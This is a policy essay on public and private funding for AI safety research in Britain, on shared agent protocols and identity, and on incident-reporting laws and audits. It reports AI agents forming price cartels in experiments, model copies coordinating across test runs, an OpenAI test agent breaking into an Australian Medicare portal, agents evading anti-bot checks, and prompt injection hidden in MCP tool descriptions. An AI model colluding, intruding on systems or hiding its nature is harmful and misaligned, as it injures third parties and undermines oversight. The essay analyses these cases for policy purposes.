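OpenAI joined the Alignment Project too late to have set its subject. The original notice on the government's grants website, also titled *The Alignment Project*, listed the same two research questions when the fund stood at £15 million and OpenAI was not yet a member. According to Business Today, OpenAI says that its money does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more of the projects that have passed vetting. This is believable because OpenAI announced its gift on 19 February, a day before the 60 awards. The reviewers had presumably done most of their work by then, although talks about the gift may have started earlier.

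The new money probably widened the programme. The partners who joined after the launch contributed about £12 million, enough for 27 average grants, and OpenAI's share alone would pay for 12. If the fund would otherwise have had only its original £15 million, nearly half of the 60 projects depended on these later contributions.

This reasoning doesn't rule out influence from companies that backed the fund from the start. Anthropic was one of them, and the published documents don't show what any backer asked for beforehand. But AISI had its own reasons for choosing alignment. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said at the launch that progress was "not happening fast enough" compared with AI development, according to Transformer.

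Companies can also steer a public programme without asking for anything, by adding money to some subjects and not others. If each pound a minister spends on alignment attracts a contribution from OpenAI or Microsoft, while a pound spent on systemic safety attracts nothing, alignment will look like better value. AISI's largest fund is for alignment and has several large companies behind it. This kind of steering could explain that, but so could AISI's scientists thinking that alignment is the most urgent problem, and we can't tell which from the sums alone.

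The public may also be paying for research that companies would have done anyway. OpenAI's answer, quoted by Business Today, is that the field needs research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". This is essentially Arrow's case for public funding of basic research, and it is convincing for much of the theory but less so for a new optimiser. The Stanford project will also test whether its method can speed up training and improve performance. If it does both, developers will have an obvious commercial reason to use it.

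AISI tests OpenAI's models, and OpenAI supplies about a fifth of AISI's best-known grant fund, which creates a potential conflict of interest. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers the OpenAI grant, which puts some distance between the two. There is no sign that AISI has softened a finding. The arrangement would still be easier to defend if AISI published each backer's contribution, since the public could then see how much the fund would lose if one of them left.

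### ARIA's programme on agents that deal with strangers

ARIA's programme starts from a different picture of the future, which its thesis summary describes as an era of many AI agents, each representing someone, rather than one all-powerful system. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the resulting programme, which has nearly £50 million, more than six times the maximum of the June call. The programme aims to let agents negotiate, coordinate and check each other's claims securely, even when some of the other agents are hostile.

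Suppose a bakery's agent wants to buy flour from a mill whose agent it has never met. The bakery will pay up to £900 and the mill will accept as little as £700, but neither wants the other to know its limit. Both agents could send their figures to a program running in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. The program would report only whether a deal is possible. ARIA is paying for agent sandboxes that use this kind of hardware, along with other security tools.

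ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects in the first group of tool-builders. At least three are about interacting agents, by the sorting rule used above. A team at the University of Edinburgh is building a system that reasons about the security of new protocols for groups of agents. The Institute for Decentralized AI, which also has a grant from the developers' AI Safety Fund, is automating the design of such protocols. Amanda Prorok at Cambridge is embedding watermarks in robots' movements, apparently so that observers can check what control program a robot is following. Her project is also partly about accountability. A fourth team is testing how well agents can find flaws in cryptographic protocols, which is closer to defence.

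The programme also funds theoretical work, including research on "self-proving" models, which learn to give a proof with each answer. Another agent could then check the proof without trusting the model or its owner.

The theory side has started slowly. In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA planned for four to six tool-building teams, three research centres and four to twelve other theory teams. It now has more tool-building teams than planned, but it began with two theory teams and is still inviting bids for the centres. This is some evidence that qualified people are scarcer than money, at least in the most mathematical part of the field. ARIA may also be spreading out its awards deliberately, since it now takes proposals every quarter and says it may make no awards in some rounds.

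The centrepiece is the Arena, a platform for open competitions in which agents will work together while others try to exploit them. The prizes run to several million pounds. ARIA wants the Arena to measure how well agents can protect themselves and how they fail, and the partners in the June call want similar measurements from their testbeds. ARIA had planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* now gives early 2027 as the opening date. The builders include Andon Labs, the company behind the Vending Bench simulations in which Claude models formed cartels.

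That history matters because secure cooperation can harm other people. A price-fixing cartel is usually fragile, since each member can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. If sellers' agents could prove to each other that they had charged the agreed price, cheating would be much harder. If they could do this in a sealed part of a chip, a competition authority would find the collusion harder to detect. The tools that protect the bakery from the mill could therefore help a group of mills overcharge bakeries. Whether the Arena reveals this problem will depend on its scoring. If a team earned points only for closing deals without being cheated, a well-run cartel would score very well.

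ARIA's aims are also partly commercial. It hopes secure agents will make many new kinds of trade possible, which would benefit payment firms and cloud companies. Some of the tools might therefore have appeared without public money. The stronger argument for ARIA's involvement is that the work is open source by default, so anyone can inspect it and build on it. A company trying to recover its costs would be more likely to keep the best parts private.

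Critics have asked whether ARIA's spending benefits the British taxpayers who fund it. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that more than £50 million from across the agency went to American technology companies and venture capital projects. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK, and that its contracts with foreign recipients ensure that benefits return to the country. For open-source security tools, the recipient's nationality matters less than whether the results are really open. But national funding does have a limit, because governments can free-ride on each other's open tools just as companies can.

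### Safeguarded AI in its present form

ARIA's other large programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, the £59 million effort that Delaney and colleagues gave as an example of public money for safety by design. Under its original approach, researchers would describe a real system, for instance a power grid, in mathematical terms and set a rule that it must never break, such as a maximum load for each line. An AI system would then design a controller for the grid and produce a proof certificate, a mathematical argument that the controller obeys the rule. A simple program could check the certificate, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote it. But the proof would apply only to the grid as the researchers had described it. If they had left out the effect of heatwaves, the controller might still overload a line during one.

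The programme has since moved closer to defensive work. ARIA's *Funded projects* page for Safeguarded AI describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, in software and in the physical world, to make society more resilient. At least seven of its theory projects have closed, perhaps only because they finished, and others continue. The open call is for cybersecurity, and much of the programme's promised output is now defensive tooling.

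| Programme | Run by | Sum | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AISI | About £4M | Effects of AI on the settings where people use it |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | £5M | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience |
| Alignment Project | AISI and partners | Over £27M | Preventing harm by misaligned systems |
| Scaling Trust | ARIA | Nearly £50M | Secure dealings between agents |
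| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59M | Mathematical verification of critical systems |

These sums are not strictly comparable, since they cover different periods and the Alignment Project includes private money. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that developers' contributions have shifted British public funding as a whole towards alignment. They also weaken the claim that nobody pays for research on agents with different owners, since ARIA, a British public body, funds it on a scale that philanthropists in this field have not matched. But ARIA mostly funds protection for the parties to a deal, and research on harm to everyone else is still much smaller in scale.

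### What a safety institute can add

AISI does several things that ARIA, a university or a foundation would find difficult. It says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. This lets it look for dangers before a model is released to the public, when the developer can still fix them easily, and the government doesn't have to take a company's word for the results. In August 2026, AISI found that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs, so its testing has already turned up group behaviour.

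AISI can also bring competitors together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the Alignment Project, alongside public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. AISI might make best use of this position by testing how unreleased models from two rival developers deal with each other, which no outsider can do alone. It could host both models and report how they behaved without showing either company the other's secrets. This would avoid many of the legal and commercial difficulties that keep the companies from running the test themselves. The test would probably cost far less than the Alignment Project, because it mainly requires the companies' permission.

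AISI's reliance on permission is also its main weakness. British law does not oblige developers to let it test their models, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse. A joint test would need two companies to agree, and the one whose agents were more likely to behave badly would have less reason to do so. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese AI development while in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A legal right of access would help AISI deal with reluctant companies, but it might also make companies less willing to share information informally, and American developers could respond by releasing some models later in Britain.

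AISI is also vulnerable to changes in government policy. It was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security". In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that housed AISI. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office and the government created an AI Taskforce to lead its AI strategy, with growth and better public services among its goals. In September Leung also became the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI therefore has a more direct route to the prime minister, but is also closer to people whose job is to promote AI.

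Reorganising an institute can drive away its staff, who are its main asset. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random. AISI may be more vulnerable to such departures than most of the civil service, because its specialists could find work at the companies whose models they test.

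ARIA has more protection. The act that created it gives it a high degree of independence in choosing what to fund, and the government allocated it at least £1 billion in the June 2025 Spending Review. ARIA and AISI lost the same parent department in July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* shows that ARIA still opened a new round of Scaling Trust on 4 September, while AISI's promised second round of alignment grants never opened. Nobody has shown that the reorganisation was the cause, but a researcher deciding whether to spend several years on a subject would reasonably trust ARIA's funding more. However, ARIA has no privileged access to unreleased models, so its researchers will have to build and test their tools mostly with publicly available ones.

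## Shared protocols and identities for AI agents

The secure tools that ARIA is funding will be of little use to an agent if the agent it is dealing with can't work with them. Agents from different companies need a shared protocol, which is a set of rules for how programs exchange messages. Companies, including frontier developers, have already written several of these public goods and made them free for anyone to use. This weakens the critics' case that developers underinvest in public goods, unless companies give away the parts that help sell their products and neglect the identifiers and logs needed to hold someone responsible.

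### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a school's bursar tells an AI agent to buy 200 chairs for at most £8,000. The agent first has to find a seller. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a furniture maker's agent publishes an agent card, which describes in a standard format what the agent can do and how to reach it. The school's agent reads the card and asks for a quote, although nobody at either organisation has set up a connection between them. The school's agent may also need to check the school's accounts, which it can do through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

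Each side then wants to know whom it is dealing with. Since March 2026, A2A has let the furniture maker sign its card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that the card came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the furniture maker is honest or that the other agent acts for the school. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords, has started work on the buyer's side of the problem. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes a working group on how a service can confirm that an agent acts for a particular user within defined limits.

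The furniture maker also needs evidence that the bursar approved the order, or the school could later disown it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides a way to verify that approval. Its second version, which Google released in April 2026, lets an agent pay unsupervised if the user approved the instructions beforehand. The school's bank or card network then moves the money. Verifiable Intent, a standard Google developed with Mastercard, keeps a tamper-proof record of what the user authorised.

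| Step | What covers it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find the seller | A2A agent cards | Little, if both sides use A2A |
| Check the school's accounts | MCP | Little, if the accounting software supports it |
| Prove whom each agent acts for | Signed cards for the seller | A settled standard for the buyer |
| Show permission | AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Wide adoption, since both are still new |
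| Pay | Banks and card networks | One method that every shop accepts |
| Leave a record | Verifiable Intent | Access for people outside the deal |
| Undo a mistake | Refunds and card disputes | A way to reverse actions other than payments |

The protocols for finding a seller and exchanging messages are the most mature, while those for payment are still competing. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) recommends that shops not wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. The payment companies are trying to limit the confusion. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) describes a joint plan to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted shopping agents while keeping their own risk controls.

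### How companies gave the protocols away

Anthropic developed MCP to solve a problem its own teams faced, and released it in November 2024. On 9 December 2025 it handed the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic co-founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft joined them in the top tier of membership (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

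By then MCP was widespread. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers, which are the programs that make tools available to agents, and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. The download figure overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. But ChatGPT and Gemini, the main rivals of Anthropic's Claude, had both adopted the protocol.

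Google launched A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow among the founding members (Linux Foundation, 2025). IBM merged its own competing protocol into A2A that August. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) announced on 17 August 2026 that A2A was joining MCP at the foundation, with the support of more than 150 organisations. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports the Agentic AI Foundation's claim that it has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250. The foundation's launch announcement named 49 members, but it has grown very fast by either count.

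Actual use is less even than these lists suggest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Twenty supported MCP, but only six supported A2A, all of them business products. The more widely supported protocol, MCP, mostly helps one customer's agent use more tools, whereas A2A also helps agents with different owners deal with each other.

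Anthropic says that donating MCP will not change how it is run, and that the same maintainers will keep making the technical decisions. The protocols are public goods because anyone can use them for free, but influence over the foundation's direction is closer to a club good because it is expensive. The Stack reports that the eight top-tier members each paid $350,000, or $2.8 million in total, for a say over strategy, budget and which new projects to accept.

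### What the giver gets

Suppose there are 10 AI products and 200 tools. If every pair needs its own connection, developers have to build 2,000 of them. With a shared protocol, each product and each tool has to support the protocol only once, which takes 210 implementations. Anthropic saves most of the effort of connecting Claude to those tools, and its customers get a more useful product.

Rivals who free-ride on a shared protocol benefit the company that gave it away. In the invented testbed example, by contrast, rivals who used the safety findings did nothing for the company that paid for them. When OpenAI adopts Anthropic's MCP, toolmakers have more reason to support the protocol, and every tool they add for ChatGPT's users can also work with Claude. By December 2025, Anthropic's directory for Claude listed more than 75 connectors built on MCP.

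Google's position is similar. It sells cloud services on which businesses run agents, and businesses will run more agents if those agents can work with ones from other suppliers. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, points out that donating AP2 looked altruistic but also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the market. Giving up ownership makes competitors more likely to adopt the protocol, because they would hesitate to depend on one that Google could change to suit itself.

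The same self-interest can also lead a company to keep a system closed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that a dominant company may gain from an identity or reputation system that doesn't recognise its competitors' agents. The paper compares this to a restaurant that can't take its Yelp reviews to Google. Basic message formats don't need philanthropic funding, because companies have good reason to share what they need others to adopt. They have less reason to share what keeps customers from leaving, so a reputation that an agent could carry between platforms is a much better candidate for outside money.

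### Binding an agent to a responsible person

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for systems outside an agent that shape how it interacts with the world. If training an agent is like teaching someone to drive, infrastructure is like traffic lights and speed cameras. One part of it is identity binding, which means confirming the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

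The researchers expect demand to come from platforms, which suffer when one person can pose as thousands. They cite a man who generated songs by computer, streamed them from fake accounts, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. Payment companies also lose money and trust to fraud, which explains why Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's group on agent payments. Google, OpenAI, and the pharmacy company CVS Health co-chair its group on authentication. Frontier developers are therefore putting staff time into accountability infrastructure, at least where it makes customers willing to let an agent shop.

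In areas other than payments, a company can have a reason to hide that its agent is automated. Many websites block automated visitors, so an agent that identifies itself may fail at a task that a disguised competitor completes. The index suggests that this incentive affects how companies build agents.

| What developers had documented by the end of 2025 | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
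| A stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Traffic that resembles an ordinary Chrome user's | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm which product sent the request. The signature does not identify the customer the agent was working for, so a victim would still need OpenAI's help to find the person responsible.

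Other developers build agents that don't identify themselves. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent, and sued in 2025. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user does what a human assistant would do, so website rules for automated crawlers shouldn't apply. This argument has some merit, since a user who could visit the page in person loses out when the website blocks the agent. But it doesn't explain why websites should be unable to distinguish agents from people.

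Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents, so some of the features they found missing may exist but be undocumented. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. An undocumented identification feature is still of little use, because a website's operator can't check a signature without knowing where to find the key. The figures also predate A2A's signed cards and FIDO's working groups, so the next edition could show improvement.

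Identity binding can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues note that less anonymity can endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and expose personal data to thieves, so they don't recommend identity binding for every use of agents. Linking a £5,000 payment to a named person is much easier to justify than identifying the user whenever an agent reads a news article.

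### Records that outsiders can use

Customers want to know what an agent has done, which should give developers a reason to keep good logs. But only ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six gave a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only warned users when they reached a limit.

People outside a deal need a different kind of record. Suppose someone's agent places fake orders with 50 furniture makers. Each maker sees only one cancelled order, which looks normal. Somebody could spot the pattern if all 50 orders carried the same identifier, but the login tokens that agents use today are specific to each service. Chan and colleagues explain that these tokens can't link an agent's activity across services or link a group of helper agents to the agent that created them. They propose agent IDs, lasting identifiers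 for each running copy of an agent, to make both links possible.

An ID is useful only if other companies recognise it, so the first developer to adopt one gets little in return for the effort. MCP, by contrast, was useful to Anthropic's own teams before any competitor adopted it. Whether a feature is useful before others adopt it is a better guide to what companies will build than whether it counts as "safety". For instance, a tool that lets a customer approve an agent's riskier actions works even if nobody else has it. Chan and colleagues expect strong demand for such tools, but doubt that companies will offer every control that would benefit customers. They suggest that an AI company might not want to let users limit how much advertising an agent looks at.

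Even a perfect record of every purchase would miss some harms. If three furniture makers' agents keep prices high by watching each other's public listings, as Claude models did in Anthropic's pricing experiment, every card can still carry a valid signature and the buyer can have approved every payment. The log would include the £8,000 the school agreed to pay, but not the £6,000 the chairs should have cost. To detect this, a competition authority would need to see prices across many deals, and no party to a single deal has much reason to pay for that.

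Developers' choices about what to document show a similar pattern. The index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). By subtraction, they found none for about 8% of the other fields. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found little information on safety. The second edition used different selection rules, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure has improved.

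### Undoing what an agent did

If a school's AI agent orders 2,000 chairs instead of 200, the school will want to cancel the order. Chan and colleagues call tools for undoing an agent's actions "rollbacks". A software company has good reason to let customers restore files that its agent deleted, because its own customers bear the loss. But cancelling an order shifts the cost to the seller. The researchers expect online sellers to resist rollbacks, because they can't predict demand if agents' orders are often cancelled, and suggest that governments could step in if the benefits are large enough. US federal law provides a precedent by giving consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

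If orders are easy to cancel and the furniture maker always pays for the agent's mistakes, the school has less reason to watch its agent and the developer has less reason to improve it. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with a premium or a charge for each claim. Some actions also can't be reversed, such as sending pupils' records to a stranger.

Stop buttons are more common. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act on their own had none. Stopping an agent limits further damage but doesn't repair the damage it has already done.

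### Shared protocols, shared weaknesses

When many agents use the same protocol, an attacker can reuse the same trick against all of them. A tool connected through MCP gives the model a description in ordinary text, so someone who controls the tool can hide instructions there. This is a form of prompt injection, and agents that read web pages are exposed to it too. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Enterprise. They found documented prompt-injection flaws in two of the five browser agents. These figures do not measure how often MCP or A2A fails, and popular products attract more people looking for flaws.

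The maintainers have strengthened identity checks. MCP's November 2025 release added a way to identify servers, and A2A added signed cards in March 2026. Both should make it harder to impersonate a genuine tool or agent, but neither helps when a genuine tool passes on a malicious web page. Developers have a clear private reason to keep working on this, because the victims include their own customers. Of the 30 agents, 18 had a programme through which outsiders could report flaws.

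Delay is a bigger worry than indifference, because a widely used protocol is hard to change. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. It has no built-in way to check that this information is true. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally brought it down worldwide. A version with checks exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it because each gains little until many others have switched. Funding security and accountability work on agent protocols is therefore likely to achieve more now than in five years, and MCP already has more than 10,000 servers that would need updating.

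### What public bodies are doing

The US government began work on shared protocols and identities for AI agents on 17 February 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST, the initiative will support leadership in international standards bodies, the development of open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. CAISI planned to hold listening sessions from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. NIST also promised research and guidelines in the following months.

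NIST presents the initiative largely as a way to speed up adoption. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) interprets the consultation papers as recognising that existing frameworks weren't built for the security, identity and governance problems of autonomous agents. The difference in emphasis could matter because guidelines aimed at adoption will probably cover what business customers ask for, such as proof that an agent has permission to use a system. They are less likely to cover what a cheated supplier or a competition authority would need.

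Three days after CAISI's launch, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) published a letter inviting proposals on secure protocols for agents. *NSF Encourages PESOSE Proposals Focused on AI Agent Protocols* (Jamison, 2026) lists identity verification, "end-to-end auditability" and zero-knowledge proofs among the features the agency wants. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. For example, an agent could prove that a registered person is responsible for it without giving the person's name, which would answer part of the privacy objection.

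Jamison does not say how much funding the call offers. It invites applications to an existing programme for open-source projects. A separate NSF programme on the security of open-source software awarded up to $12 million to eight teams, an average of up to $1.5 million each. Grants of that size would pay for working software, but the American effort would still be far smaller than ARIA's Scaling Trust programme unless the NSF funded dozens of them. The call's subject is well chosen, though, because no single company has much reason to be the first to build a public agent ID with good privacy protection.

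None of these bodies can make a company use what they produce. NIST publishes guidance but cannot fine anyone who ignores it. The Linux Foundation decides what goes into the official version of A2A, but a developer can modify the protocol or avoid it. Robots.txt, a file that websites use to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone, is also voluntary. Developers state that their crawlers respect the file for only 6 of the 30 agents in the index, and agents working for a particular user often ignore it.

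A certificate of good behaviour isn't necessarily reliable. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because the worst websites had the most to gain from the seal.

Rules are much easier to enforce for an organisation that can refuse to do business with those who break them. A card network can reject payments from unidentified agents, and a marketplace can close their accounts. Government services can do the same. If a tax office or health service required a recognised ID from every agent that filed a return or booked an appointment, developers would have to support IDs to keep users who rely on agents for these tasks. They would then have little reason not to offer the same IDs to shops and other websites.

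## Outside audits and incident reports

A company gains when rivals adopt a protocol it gives away, but it may only lose by letting outsiders inspect its safety work or by admitting that one of its agents has broken into a computer system. Free-riding is therefore only part of the problem. A developer that feared the result of an audit could refuse it even if a charity offered to pay for all of it.

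### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent was asked to research medical spending in Australia, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of some internal files, obtained a list of others, and left a small test file there.

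The direct harm was small, because the portal does not hold sensitive information and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not noticed the break-in, so Australia depended on OpenAI to report it. Emails and messages released in parliament on 23 November show how long that took.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
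|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it from news reports | 97 |

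Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the breach to 18 June, so it counts one more day before the email. By either count, about two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. The team found it in a review of past test and training runs, which numbered in the billions. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened those 54 days.

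The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the day it traced the attack to its own agents. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so silence would have gained OpenAI very little. The difference is what one would expect if companies report faster when the victim already knows, though two cases can't establish a pattern and the Hugging Face attack was much more serious.

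The report hurt OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and criticised the company publicly at the United Nations, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. Information Age says the affair also strengthened the case for the AI safety law the government wants to introduce in 2027.

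Most of Albanese's criticism was about the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice, and a company that had telephoned the right official within three days would probably have been criticized less. Another developer might nonetheless conclude from this case that it is safer not to search its old records. Governments that want more reports could make the benefit of reporting quickly explicit, for example by promising lower penalties to companies that search for incidents and report them promptly.

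### What the reporting laws cover

The new American state laws on incident reporting probably would not have required OpenAI to report this incident, in which an AI agent hacked a government website. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of a model and loss of control over one, count only if somebody is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape its controls, in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

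The Medicare breach killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, and nobody has reported that the agent deceived OpenAI. The break-in at Hugging Face is a less clear case, because hundreds of agents used a message board that their developer did not understand. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that an attack on an automatic grader did not make a catastrophe more likely.

The answer is likely to be similar in the other two states with such laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Of the three, only SB 53 was in force in June 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

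The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident is wider, and includes a single death, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An unreleased model reading file names on an Australian server would probably fall outside the European definition too.

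If the Illinois rule had covered the breach, and OpenAI had known enough on 12 August to report it, the deadline would have been 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to the Illinois emergency management agency and the state's attorney general. They may pass reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but the act does not require anyone to tell the victim. The developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

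Outsiders will not learn much from the reports either. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the agency will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in January 2029. This secrecy encourages companies to write more frankly, because a competitor or an injured person's lawyer can't ask for a copy. But a security team at another company needs to know how an agent escaped, which it can't learn from a yearly total.

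Companies have begun to publish some of this themselves. On 16 September, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware points out that the Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known of it for a month. Incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", under which the company aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying public notice is reasonable, because announcing a flaw before the victim has repaired it helps attackers, but the victim needs the information immediately.

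### Why a small fine may not be enough

A simple calculation, again with invented figures, shows why a duty to report can be weak. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer *C* in lost business and legal trouble. If it stays silent, there is a probability *p* that the incident comes out anyway, in which case it suffers damage *D* and a fine *F*. A developer that cares only about money reports the incident if

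*p* × (*D* + *F*) > *C*.

If *C* and *D* are both $20 million and *p* is one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $180 million for silence to have a higher expected cost than reporting. The bill that passed the Illinois Senate caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for the law as signed. With a $1 million fine, the developer would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 95%.

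The result changes a lot if the public punishes concealment more than the incident itself. If *D* is $100 million because customers stop trusting a company that hid an incident, about a one-in-five chance of discovery is enough to deter concealment, even with the small fine. Most of the deterrent then comes from damage to reputation, and a law helps most by raising the odds that hidden incidents are discovered.

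The Illinois act does this partly by relying on staff to report problems. It forbids developers to punish employees who handle safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Outside auditors can also raise the odds of finding problems, depending on what they are allowed to examine.

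### Why a company might want an auditor

Developers also have reasons to accept outside audits. A hospital or bank choosing between two AI suppliers can't judge their safety work itself, and may prefer the one that has been audited. An insurer might also charge an audited developer less. Neither the Illinois act nor California's SB 813 requires developers to carry insurance, so this second incentive depends on customers or investors insisting on coverage.

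Protection in court is a stronger incentive, and California considered offering it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have given civil immunity to developers whose models a private body had certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), this protection at one stage took the form of a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise.

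Many developers would have wanted that certificate, but they would also have looked for the most lenient certifier. A lenient certificate would have weakened the liability that gives companies a reason to prevent harm. The legislature dropped the presumption. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a recognised audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for damages. A developer can show a good audit to a jury, but the jury can still decide that the developer was careless.

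Companies also want to avoid fifty sets of state rules. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. The Illinois act bars cities from adding their own rules for frontier models. It also lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, if that law also requires outside audits.

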